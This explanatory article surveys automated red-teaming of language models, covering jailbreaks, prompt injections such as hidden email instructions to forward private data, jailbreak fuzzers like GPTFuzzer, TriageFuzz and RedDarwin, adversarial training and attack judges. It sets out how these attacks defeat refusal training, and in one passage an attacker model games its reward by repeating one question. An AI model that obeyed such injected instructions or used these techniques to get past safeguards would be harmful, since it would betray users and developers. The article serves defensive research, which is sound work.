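# Continuous automated red-teaming with jailbreak fuzzers and its effect on the robustness of language models

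## Jailbreaks, fuzzing and adversarial training

Continuous automated red-teaming finds and repairs weaknesses in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A program writes attack prompts, sends them to a model and records which ones make it misbehave. The developer trains the next version of the model on the attacks that worked, and the program attacks that version. Programs that search by altering known attacks are called jailbreak fuzzers, after an older kind of tool for finding bugs in software. The training step comes from research on image classifiers.

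*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

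### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model trained never to write insults might refuse a direct request for one, but supply insults as dialogue when the same user asks for a comedy scene in which two rival bakers quarrel. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper on a trained attacker model, lists rewording, role-play and indirection among the usual methods. It focuses on more serious topics than insults, namely self-harm, illicit advice, and biological, chemical and cyber risks.

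A prompt injection is an instruction that overrides a higher-priority one. An instruction's priority depends on its source. The system message and the developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's messages, and then by whatever the model's tools return, such as web pages and files. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy and trains its models to follow it.

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instruction. In one example from OpenAI's training tasks, a high-priority message tells the model never to reveal a PIN, and an attacker writing as the user tries to extract it. The PIN itself is worthless, and a few lines of code can check whether it appears in the reply.

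An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in a page, email, file or tool result that the model reads while doing something else. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message tells the assistant to end its summary with a limerick. If the limerick appears, the assistant has followed an instruction from someone other than the user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that worries Google DeepMind, in which the message tells the assistant to forward the user's private emails to the attacker.

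Shi and colleagues count a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompt injection, while Wallace and colleagues treat jailbreaks separately. Separating the two is more convenient because resistance to one doesn't imply resistance to the other. As Shi and colleagues point out, a model that never produces forbidden content could still obey an injected instruction to forward an email, since forwarding email is a legitimate task for an assistant.

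Users can still talk a model out of refusing after refusal training. The training adjusts the model's weights on a finite set of examples until it is likely to refuse similar requests, but nobody specifies which requests count as similar. The model doesn't learn a rule that it checks before each answer. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) give one example in *GPTFUZZER*, the paper that introduced an early jailbreak fuzzer. An updated version of ChatGPT resisted a jailbreak that had worked on its predecessor, but complied once they added some text to the beginning. Wallace and colleagues describe the same problem at the scale of a production model, noting that sets of known attacks are limited in size and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them.

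Prompt injections are also hard to prevent because instructions and data reach the model as one stretch of text, and current models don't perfectly tell them apart. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, which makes sense if the attack is itself an instruction. They cite an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully remove this kind of vulnerability, so the practical aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

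### What fuzzing does for software

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random or half-random inputs in the hope that one of them breaks it. The technique dates from 1990. The tool on which Yu and colleagues modelled their jailbreak fuzzer is Michał Zalewski's *american fuzzy lop*, or AFL, released in 2013. Somewhat simplified, it works like this:

1. Load a few ordinary input files into a queue.
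2. Take the next file and trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.
3. Mutate the file many times over: flip bits, add small numbers, delete or insert blocks, splice it with another file.
4. Run the program on each mutated file.
5. If a mutated file makes the program do something new, add it to the queue.
6. Go back to step 2.

In step 5, "something new" means a jump between blocks of instructions that AFL has not seen before, or a markedly different number of repetitions of an old one. AFL records these jumps by inserting a small piece of code at every branch point of the program under test. Runs through blocks A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks but make different jumps, so AFL tells them apart. AFL keeps a file in the queue if it produces something new and discards it otherwise.

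AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a description of AFL kept by its successor project, reports a large effect in a test on a standard Unix utility. The test started from a dummy text file that exercised 163 distinct jumps. Blind mutation raised that figure to 265, while AFL's method raised it to 2,597 in a comparable number of cycles. Most of the files that AFL kept along the way had caused no failure, but each got a little deeper into the program and gave the next mutation a better place to start.

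Two parts of this have no counterpart in a language model. The first is the crash. A program that receives a fatal signal from the operating system has failed, with no interpretation needed. For bugs that don't cause a crash, Zalewski suggests adding a check that aborts the program, for instance when two arithmetic libraries give different answers to the same sum. A language model given a jailbreak returns more text, and whether that text counts as a failure depends on what it means. Every jailbreak fuzzer therefore needs a judge, which is a classifier, model or programmatic check that decides whether the attack succeeded. For the PIN task, the judge can be as reliable as Zalewski's abort. For advice on something dangerous, the judge is usually another model, which can miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes.

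The second missing part is coverage. A language model carries out much the same sequence of arithmetic operations whatever the prompt, so a record of the jumps in its code would hardly distinguish a recipe request from a successful attack. A fuzzer that reaches the model only through its public interface also has no access to its internals. Yu and colleagues' fuzzer therefore keeps only the prompts that succeed, and lacks the intermediate inputs that AFL builds on. It also can't measure how much of the model it has tested, so a red-teamer who finds no jailbreak knows only that this search found none within its budget, whereas a software tester who finds no crash can at least report which branches ran.

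### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Suppose a search does turn up attacks. The obvious remedy is to train the model on them, and researchers call this adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses. In a notation that suits language models as well as images, the objective is

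$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,\max_{a \in A} L(\theta, x, a)\,\right]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *x* is an input drawn from a distribution *D*, such as the requests that users send. *A* is the set of permitted attacks, and *a* is one attack from that set. The loss *L*(θ, *x*, *a*) increases as the model behaves worse on *x* under attack *a*. E denotes the average over inputs.

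The inner maximum in the formula represents the attacker, who chooses for each input the permitted attack that does the most damage to the current model. The outer minimum represents the developer, who looks for parameters that make this worst-case damage small on average. In practice, training alternates between the two by finding a damaging attack, replacing the original input with the attacked one, taking an ordinary training step, and repeating.

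Solving this would give a guarantee that training on a list of known attacks can't. If the maximum loss is small, the loss is small for every attack in *A*, including the ones nobody has thought of. The guarantee covers only attacks in *A*, though. Mądry and colleagues worked with images and let the attacker change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, so their guarantee would cover only such changes.

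The inner problem proved manageable for images. The attacker starts from a random permitted change, shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has changed too much back into the permitted range, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure 100,000 times on each of several images and reached nearly the same loss every time. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no attack relying on the same gradient information would do much better. But a good approximation to the worst attack did not by itself produce a robust model. Their hardened networks classified only about 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

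Text makes the inner problem much harder. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the version for language models as a loss with two parts. The first is computed on the most effective jailbreak the search can find, and training on it makes a safe reply more probable and the harmful reply less probable. The second is computed on ordinary questions and keeps the normal answers probable. Without the second part, a model could lower its loss by refusing every request, an extreme case of over-refusal (refusing or mishandling legitimate requests).

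The trouble lies in finding "the most effective jailbreak". A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and there is no such thing as a slight step from one token to the next. Trying everything is out of the question: a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different strings of just twenty. Fu and Wang describe the two alternatives, heuristic search over tokens and rewriting of the whole prompt by people or by other models, and both are expensive. (The method they study themselves avoids the search by perturbing the vectors of numbers into which a model converts its tokens.)

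*A* is also hard to define for language models. For images, it can be defined by a limit on the change per pixel, which is crude but definite. A jailbreak may be a paraphrase, a story, a translation or a ten-turn conversation, and no measure of distance separates the attacks that belong in *A* from the rest. Shi and colleagues decline to call any model truly robust because they consider it intractable to enumerate all possible attacks.

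For text, a search can only approximate the inner maximum, and it can err only by underestimating it, because the worst attack is at least as damaging as any attack the search finds. The developer therefore minimises a figure that may be well below the true maximum. If that figure falls during training, it isn't enough on its own to show whether the model has become more robust or the search has become too weak to find the attacks that remain.

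### From hand-written to machine-written attacks

For some years, people wrote the attacks. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 of them, a large set for the time. In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the work in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. In their method, developed at DeepMind, one language model writes test questions, the target model replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies.

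In the main experiment, the researchers tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters for offensive language. They gave the question-writing model little more than the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. Of the half a million questions it generated, 3.7% (18,444) drew an offensive reply. The comparison set, written by hand by paid adversaries, contained 2,598 questions.

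These were mostly plain questions, and few of them would count as jailbreaks today, but the paper already contains much of what came later. In one variant, the researchers picked earlier questions, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, and showed them to the question-writing model as examples, which is close to what a fuzzer does with its seeds. In another, they trained that model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply it provoked. In its most aggressive setting, this version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had found that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked, and kept asking that. Thousands of such similar questions are little more useful as training data than a single example.

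Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to human testers, and the data support this. Of the human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method, so the two were partly finding different failures. According to Shi and colleagues, DeepMind's staff found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand but soon found it impossible to scale the work, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next and new versions kept arriving. Hand-made attacks also covered too narrow a range, so a model trained on them may still fail on unseen attacks in the same scenario.

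### The loop

These pieces form a cycle called the red-teaming loop. In the email assistant example, the attacker tries to make the defender, the model under attack, send private data to an outside address. The loop starts from seeds, here a few injected instructions that worked on an earlier model. A mutator turns one or more seeds into a new prompt, for example by rephrasing one or merging two. In a more recent design, an attacker model writes the new prompt itself. The program places the new prompt in an invented inbox and has the defender summarise the mail. The judge checks whether the defender called the send function with the private data. If it did, the program adds the attack to the seeds.

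Once enough attacks have accumulated, the developer sets some aside for testing and mixes the rest into the training data along with ordinary tasks. Training rewards the defender for ignoring the planted instruction and still delivering the summary. The search then starts again on the new model, where many of the old attacks should fail. The search approximates the inner maximum in the formula, and the training approximates the outer minimum. Google DeepMind runs its attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. OpenAI has used successive trained attackers, the forerunners of GPT-Red, on each production model since GPT-5.2.

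The new model's resistance to attacks in its own training data is expected and proves little. A harder test uses held-out attacks, which are attacks, types of attack or whole settings that the developer kept out of training. But a held-out attack may still be static, meaning that someone fixed it in advance without regard to the defence it would meet. Real attackers can study the hardened model, see what it now refuses and search for something else. Shi and colleagues found that small adaptations of this sort defeated many defences that had done well on a static test set. Developers therefore need to test whether any model that comes out of the loop resists both attacks it was not trained on and attackers who adapt to it.

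## How a jailbreak fuzzer searches for attacks

A jailbreak fuzzer chooses a known attack and a way to alter it, and repeats this thousands of times. Yu and colleagues modelled GPTFuzzer on AFL in 2023, and later fuzzers borrow its parts or use it as a baseline. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presented a revised version at the USENIX Security conference. Both papers report attacks on models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so their success rates are out of date. But at least one fuzzer from 2026 still uses the search algorithm with small changes.

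### One cycle of GPTFuzzer

GPTFuzzer's seeds are templates, meaning prompts with a gap in them. The text around the gap sets up a scenario, and any question can go into the gap, so a single template can serve for hundreds of questions. Yu and colleagues began with 77 templates that people had written by hand. They left out templates that worked for only one particular question, and they rewrote multi-turn attacks as single messages so that each test would cost one query. A cycle then runs as follows:

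1. Choose a template from the pool.
2. Pick one of five mutators at random and have a helper model (GPT-3.5) apply it.
3. Put the target question into the gap of the new template.
4. Send the resulting prompt to the defender.
5. Have the judge classify the reply as harmful or harmless.
6. If the reply is harmful, add the new template to the pool. Otherwise discard it.

Flipping random bits, as AFL does, would turn a template into gibberish, so GPTFuzzer uses the helper model to edit templates instead. Each mutator is an instruction to that model. "Generate" creates a new template in the same style with different content, and "crossover" blends two templates. "Expand" adds material at the beginning, because the helper model often failed to insert it anywhere else. "Shorten" condenses the template, and "rephrase" rewrites every sentence while keeping the meaning. The helper model's output is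 partly random, so the same mutator can turn one template into many different ones.

The judge is a small classifier that the researchers trained and tested on 7,700 replies they had labelled by hand. Its labels matched theirs 96% of the time on replies to questions held out from training. Its errors do some harm because a template that passes by mistake is added to the pool of seeds.

The fuzzer can work on one question, stopping at the first success, or on many. With a set of 100 questions, it tries each new template on all of them, and the template's reward is the share of questions that drew a harmful reply. A template enters the pool if it succeeds on at least one question. Each template uses 100 queries, so a limit of 50,000 queries allows only 500 new templates.

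### Choosing the next seed

The fuzzer has 500 tries, so it matters a lot which templates it mutates. When Yu and colleagues tried the 77 seed templates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta with thorough refusal training, 47 failed on all 100 questions, and the best succeeded on 20. Giving every template an equal turn would waste most of the tries, but always mutating the current best would ignore any template that had merely been unlucky in its first few.

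Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler wants to find the machine that pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. A standard solution, UCB1 (short for "upper confidence bound"), gives each seed the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

and picks the seed with the highest one. Here *s* is the number of successes the seed has had in *n* tries, and *N* is the number of tries for all seeds together. The first term is the seed's success rate so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the seed gets more tries. Suppose that three seeds have had 26 tries between them:

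| Seed | Successes | Tries | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The fuzzer selects C next, even though C has never worked, because a single failure is weak evidence. If C fails three more times, its score drops to 1.30 while B's rises to 1.36, so the fuzzer then selects B. GPTFuzzer's version of the formula multiplies the bonus by an adjustable constant and divides by *n* + 1 instead of *n*, so even an untried template has a finite score.

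Yu and colleagues found that when a template succeeded early, a plain bandit tended to keep returning to it, and the pool filled up with its descendants. To prevent this, they stored the templates as a family tree, with the 77 originals directly below the root and each successful mutant below its parent. The fuzzer chooses a seed by Monte Carlo tree search, starting at the root and repeatedly moving to the highest-scoring child. After the test, it updates the record of every template on that path. A template's score therefore reflects its descendants' results as well as its own, whereas a plain bandit scores each template only on its own results.

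Yu and colleagues change ordinary tree search in two ways and call the result MCTS-Explore. Ordinary tree search always descends to the end of a branch, so once a template has a successful child, the fuzzer never mutates that template again. MCTS-Explore instead has a 10% chance of stopping at each step. Ordinary tree search can also keep selecting later and later descendants of the same template. To discourage this, MCTS-Explore subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every node on the path, though any success still earns at least 0.2. For example, a template that succeeds on 60 of 100 questions would earn 0.3 on a path of three nodes and the minimum of 0.2 on a path of five.

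Yu and colleagues compared the selection rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 50,000 queries for each rule and 100 questions on which every original template had failed. In the table, ASR is the share of those questions that drew a harmful reply, first with the best new template alone and then with the five best, counting a question if any of the five succeeded.

| Selection rule | Best template | Five best together |
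|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Each in turn | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| Plain bandit (UCB) | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary tree search | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| MCTS-Explore | 57.8% | 85.0% |

Most of the gain comes from using feedback, which adds about 20 percentage points for the best template. The tree adds much less. The ordinary version did slightly worse than the plain bandit, and it pulled ahead only with the two corrections, by about 4 points for the best template and 3 for the best five. The results for MCTS-Explore had standard deviations of 3.0 and 3.6 points over five runs, so some of that lead may be due to chance. All the figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best templates by their scores on the same 100 questions.

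### Revived attacks or new ones

Yu and colleagues also ran the fuzzer on each of these 100 questions separately, with a limit of 500 queries per question. It found a working jailbreak for about 97 of them on GPT-3.5, after 225 queries on average, and for 90 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, after 345. Each question cost five or six US cents. None of the original templates had worked on any of these questions, so the fuzzer can clearly revive attacks that have stopped working, but it's less clear that it can invent new ones.

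An experiment in the earlier paper shows how much its fuzzer relied on human-written seeds. Yu and colleagues ran the fuzzer from different subsets of the templates on 46 questions for which Llama-2-7B-Chat had resisted all the original templates. Starting from the five best templates, the fuzzer jailbroke the model on all 46 questions, with an average of 22 queries. Starting from all 77 templates, it succeeded on 43 questions, with an average of 178 queries. Starting from the 47 templates that had never worked on this model, it succeeded on 21, with an average of 359.

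A larger query budget made up for most of the difference. With 50,000 queries spread over 100 questions, the five best templates generated from the failed seeds together succeeded on 93% of the questions, compared with 96% for those generated from the best seeds. Yu and colleagues concluded that the failed templates still contained sound techniques, which mutation could strengthen. That is plausible, but it means the fuzzer was improving existing attacks. They acknowledge that the new templates often share expressions and structures with the seeds, and that new patterns of attack are hard to find this way.

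The mutators make this outcome likely. Crossover, expand, shorten and rephrase all keep much of the content of the templates they modify, and generate keeps the style. When the researchers allowed only one mutator at a time, crossover did best, with 47% for the best template, and shorten did worst, with 23%. All five together reached 60%. Mixing two templates seems to help more than modifying one, but even crossover can only combine templates already in the pool.

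Both papers use drawings of the search tree as their evidence for diversity. Under UCB, a few of the original templates have very many descendants and most have none, while MCTS-Explore spreads its mutations more evenly. But ancestry is a poor guide to how different two attacks are. Two role-play scenarios can descend from different seeds and still use the same trick. If they do, a model that learns to recognize one may well recognize the other.

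The bred templates also worked on models other than the ones used to breed them. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues bred templates on three models at once and rewarded a template only if it succeeded on all three. The five best templates then got several other models, including Llama-2-70B, an early Claude and Google's PaLM 2, to answer more than 80% of 100 new questions. They did worst on the first version of Gemini, which the researchers suspected Google had red-teamed more heavily.

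### Getting by with fewer queries

A few hundred queries per question cost a developer almost nothing when it attacks its own model, but it would still rather spend the same budget on more questions. An outsider who sends that many may run into rate limits or lose the account. Several later fuzzers therefore try to find attacks with fewer queries. Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, describe one of these fuzzers, TurboFuzzLLM (2025), as GPTFuzzer with more mutators and a more adaptive way of choosing among them.

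*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriageFuzz, a fuzzer that takes a different approach. It is based on the observation that a refusal usually depends on a few words. If someone asks for an abusive poem about a neighbour, "abusive" probably matters far more than "poem", and a mutator that replaces "poem" with "verse" has wasted a query. The words that matter are hard to find without access to the defending model's internals.

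Their solution is to look inside another model. They trained a simple classifier for each of several open models, which reads the activations in a middle layer and estimates how likely the model is to refuse a prompt. When they ranked the same prompts by these estimates, the rankings from most pairs of models had a correlation of around 0.9. What one model tends to refuse, others tend to refuse too, so an open model can stand in for a closed one. TriageFuzz uses Llama 3.1 8B as the stand-in and works in five steps:

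1. Switch off the stand-in's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) one at a time, and find the head whose absence most disturbs the internal pattern associated with refusal. This happens only once.
2. For each candidate prompt, measure how much attention that head pays to each token.
3. Have an attacker model group the highest-scoring tokens into one to three phrases and rewrite those phrases, changing the rest only as grammar and sense require.
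4. Send the new variants to the defender, and stop if one succeeds.
5. If all of them fail, estimate how refusal-prone each variant is, and spend more of the next round's mutations on the least refusal-prone ones.

Step 5 restores the ability to build on attempts that make partial progress, which GPTFuzzer lost when it adapted AFL. TriageFuzz can build on prompts that nearly succeed because it roughly estimates how close they came.

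Chen and colleagues tested TriageFuzz on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and measured the share of requests that drew a harmful reply within 25 queries. Against Llama 3 8B, TriageFuzz reached 88% and GPTFuzzer 3%. PAIR and TAP, two methods in which an attacker model refines its prompts based on the target's replies, reached 29.5% and 48.5%. The gap was narrower on Qwen2.5-7B, where TriageFuzz reached 94.5% and the other three between 67.5% and 76%. On GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, TriageFuzz reached 84%.

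A limit of 25 queries puts GPTFuzzer at a disadvantage, since it needed hundreds in its own experiments, and the count excludes all the work done on the stand-in. TriageFuzz still saves many queries, but it does so by staying close to its starting prompt. It rewrites up to three phrases, keeps the request intact and stops at the first success. That suits a developer who wants to know whether a given request can get through at all, though it's less suitable for collecting varied training data.

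### Fuzzing the chat template

Chat software wraps each conversation in a chat template (unrelated to GPTFuzzer's scenario templates) before sending it to the model. The template contains the system message, the earlier messages, labels for who is speaking, separators between messages, and a cue for the model to begin its answer. Shen and colleagues built a fuzzer that mutates this template, using one mutation rule for each of the five elements, and leaves the harmful question unchanged.

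Crude changes to the wrapper can get past a refusal without producing a useful answer. In one example, a model without its template just repeated itself. The fuzzer therefore tests every mutant on both harmful and ordinary questions. A mutant enters the search tree only if its attack success rate is above average and the model's accuracy on the ordinary questions hardly falls. The fuzzer selects from the tree with MCTS-Explore and regularly prunes branches that have stopped improving. It chooses mutation rules using a second bandit-like score, which includes a bonus for rules it has seldom used.

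Shen and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 98.2% on twelve open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, with a 1.1% loss in accuracy. In these tests, the attacker runs the model and can edit anything it reads. Users of a commercial service usually can't edit the wrapper, so the attack has to imitate one inside an ordinary message. It still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on five commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

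An altered wrapper is a different kind of attack from a role-play story, and a defence that looks for suspicious stories would miss it. Earlier researchers had already shown that removing or overflowing the template could produce jailbreaks, and Shen and colleagues chose the five elements and wrote a rule for each. The fuzzer only found effective variants within the space they had defined.

### Combining tactics

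A search might find new attacks by applying old ones one after another. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest version of this idea, using twelve mutators that included translation, paraphrase and fictional framing. It applied every ordered pair of different mutators, 132 in all, to 520 harmful requests. The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

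Both changes made by a pair of mutators had to be recognisable in the final prompt, and the pair's ASR had to exceed that of either mutator alone. The first requirement is there because the second mutator can undo the first one's change. If one mutator disguises the spelling of a sentence and the next paraphrases it, the paraphrase may well come out in normal spelling. The chain then has the same effect as paraphrasing alone but takes twice the computation.

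Most pairs of mutators did no better than the stronger mutator alone, though a small share did clearly better, and which pairs worked depended on the model. Bugnot and colleagues chose older models because newer ones might have blocked the weak mutators and left nothing to compare, so their results are a better guide to how mutators interact than to the danger for current models. They also fixed every chain of mutators in advance, whereas a fuzzer can abandon a chain that works badly.

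*WildTeaming* (Jiang et al., 2024) collects jailbreak tactics from conversations between real users and chatbots, then combines them at random. Because a great many people unknowingly contributed tactics, the search has much more varied material than 77 templates could provide. Random combination also keeps the search from getting stuck in one family, as a bandit can. But if tactics interfere with one another as often as the twelve mutators did, many of the random combinations are wasted.

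*Adaptive Instruction Composition* (2026) replaces the random draw with a contextual bandit, which learns to predict success from a description of each option. If one combination of a fictional setting and a technical question succeeds, the estimates for similar combinations also rise, including those the program has never tried. UCB1 wouldn't work as well because it keeps a separate record for each option. A collection of 1,000 tactics contains 499,500 pairs, so the program would try hardly any pair twice.

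This kind of learning steers the search towards attacks that have worked before. Perez and colleagues' trained attacker, for example, kept generating questions about invisibility. A contextual bandit rewarded only for success also tends to repeat attacks, so it needs either an exploration bonus like UCB1's or a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones.

### Keeping one attack of each kind

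*Rainbow Teaming* (2024), by Samvelyan and colleagues, keeps the pool of attacks varied by arranging it as a grid, with types of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other. One cell might hold the best attack found so far that uses role-play to get help with fraud, and the next cell the best one that uses a hypothetical question. In each round, the program takes an attack from the grid, has a model rewrite it to fit a chosen cell, compares the result with the attack already there, and keeps the better one.

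Each attack therefore competes only with others in its cell, so the search keeps a mediocre attack if it is the best of its kind and discards an excellent one if it finds a slightly better attack for the same cell. GPTFuzzer would keep both and then concentrate on the families that score best. The resulting pool also makes better training data, because a thousand variations on one trick can occupy only one cell for each type of risk. Samvelyan and colleagues report that fine-tuning models on data from the search made them considerably safer without reducing their general capabilities.

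The number of filled cells is a simple measure of diversity, but it depends on which attack styles people chose to include in the grid. If the search finds a style that nobody listed, the program has to file the attack under an existing label and may discard it in favor of a familiar one.

Other ways to measure how much two attacks differ also have flaws. Counting the words they share would make a translation of an old attack look completely new. Having a model convert each attack into a vector that represents its meaning, then measuring the distance between vectors, handles translations better. But two attacks that use the same role-play may still end up far apart because one asks about fraud and the other about explosives. For training, two attacks are different if learning to resist one doesn't help a model resist the other. Testing that requires a training run, which takes far too much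 compute to repeat for every pair.

### Mutating the method instead of the prompt

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mutates the procedure that produces the text, whereas all the programs above mutate the text and leave the procedure more or less fixed. It turns 47 published jailbreak methods into small programs with a common interface. Some fill in a template, while others run their own search or hold a conversation over several turns. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, then edits these programs. It can revise one, merge parts of two, or write a new one after studying the existing collection and the record of past failures.

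The agent tests each new program on 50 harmful requests and four defenders, reads the full transcripts, and makes further changes. A program joins the collection only if it beats its parent, or comparable programs if it has no parent. Failed programs are discarded, but the agent can still read their transcripts.

When RedDarwin picks two programs to merge, it uses a different kind of bandit from UCB1. It judges each program by the success of its offspring, because a mediocre attack may contain a part that works very well elsewhere. Suppose a program has three offspring with ASRs of 90%, 80% and 70%. The successes add up to 2.4 and the failures to 0.6. RedDarwin adds 1 to each sum and describes the program's value as a parent by a Beta(3.4, 1.6) distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with its mean at 0.68. An untested program gets Beta(1, 1), which is flat over the whole range. RedDarwin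 then chooses parents by drawing a random number from each program's curve. The proven program usually gets a higher number than the untested one, but not always.

Revision improved 44 of the 47 original methods and raised their mean ASR from 18.8% to 47.3%. One method, which replaced words with emoji, went from 0.5% to 60.5% after the agent kept the emoji and rebuilt almost everything else. Merged programs beat their better parent by 10.7 percentage points on average. They did much better than the blind chains in Bugnot and colleagues' experiment, as expected, since the agent can read the transcripts and reorganise both parts to fit. But these scores were measured on the same requests and defenders that guided the search.

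For a stricter test, Ma and colleagues froze the collection and tried the best programs on 50 new requests. On three models not used in the search, the evolved programs averaged 64.6% and the original ones 37.5%. Individual results varied widely: one evolved program fell from 96.5% during the search to 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, while another rose from 78% to 84%. A developer who kept only the top scorer from the search could have missed the attack that worked best on the next model.

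In the last experiment, a coding agent could choose programs from the collection and adapt them as it went, with at most ten queries per request. It succeeded on all 50 requests against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and on 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The result for Sol may be partly because one of the four defenders used in the search was a smaller model from the same family. The agent itself also contributed to the results. In a smaller comparison with 20 requests against Gemini, it succeeded on five without any programs, on ten with the original 47 and on fifteen with the whole collection.

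To find where the stronger attacks came from, Ma and colleagues broke 65 successful programs down into 364 distinct mechanisms, such as a way of encoding the request or a rule for what to do after a refusal. The same mechanisms often recurred, even in programs the agent had written without a parent. The most common mechanisms weren't consistently found in the strongest attacks, and many strong attacks succeeded because they combined mechanisms in an unusual way. One combined a multilingual disguise with a persuasive scenario, and neither method had done as well alone. RedDarwin moves further from its seeds than GPTFuzzer did because it can change how an attack proceeds as well as how it reads, but much of what it finds is still a new combination of published techniques.

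## How attacks are scored and robustness is measured

Because fuzzers produce replies much faster than people can read them, the judge's verdicts guide the search, select the training data and determine the attack success rate (ASR) that a developer reports.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This takes almost no compute, but it misjudges replies that refuse in other words, or that apologise and then comply. When Yu and colleagues tested string matching, it caught only 34% of real jailbreaks.

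GPTFuzzer's judge is a classifier fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a small language model. It labeled 1,540 replies in 37 seconds, whereas GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half. Yu and colleagues counted a reply as a jailbreak if it supplied the forbidden content, with or without warnings, but not if it adopted the requested role and withheld the content. On its validation set, the classifier caught 94% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the other replies.

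For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 requests, 110 of which include an image, and trained Llama 2 13B to judge replies by imitating GPT-4's verdicts. In each of 15 rounds, they collected 10,000 to 15,000 replies and added those on which the two models disagreed to the training data. Vague replies and mere discussion of the topic don't count as successes, but a failed attempt at the task does. For example, an attack that asks for malicious code succeeds even if the model's code has a bug, because the benchmark tests whether the model refuses, not how well it programs.

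StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) has a model score replies using a written rubric. A refusal scores 0, and any other reply scores up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing it is. Gao (2026) notes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that Souly and colleagues found many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning the attacked model had stopped refusing but said little of substance. StrongREJECT's standard suits a developer who wants to know how much help an attacker would get, while HarmBench's suits one who wants to train a model to refuse.

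Programmatic checks are less open to dispute. In Shi and colleagues' email scenario, an attack succeeds only if Gemini sends the private data to the attacker's address; writing out the function call as text doesn't count. This check gives an automated search little guidance, because a near miss scores the same as a refusal. For one of their attacks, the researchers therefore guided the search by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn Gemini's output into the desired function call.

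Someone also has to specify the bad outcome before a program can check for it. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an attacker can use an indirect prompt injection to cause anything the user didn't want, such as a reply in another language. No single grader covers all these goals, so the paper's method generates the rewards automatically.

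### How often judges agree with people

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Yu and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues, and *JailbreakBench* (2024), another benchmark of harmful requests, did so on different sets of replies. They also used different lists of refusal phrases and different instructions to GPT-4. The table gives the share of replies on which each judge agreed with the human label.

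| Judge | GPTFuzzer's labels | HarmBench's labels | JailbreakBench's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 71% | 70% | 56% |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 96% | 75% | not reported |
| HarmBench's classifier | not reported | 93% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 88% | above 90% |

Both classifiers did much better on their own developers' labels. GPTFuzzer's validation set contained new questions, but the replies all came from ChatGPT and the prompts used the same 77 templates as the training data. The human labels aren't perfect either, since the three experts who labelled JailbreakBench's replies agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

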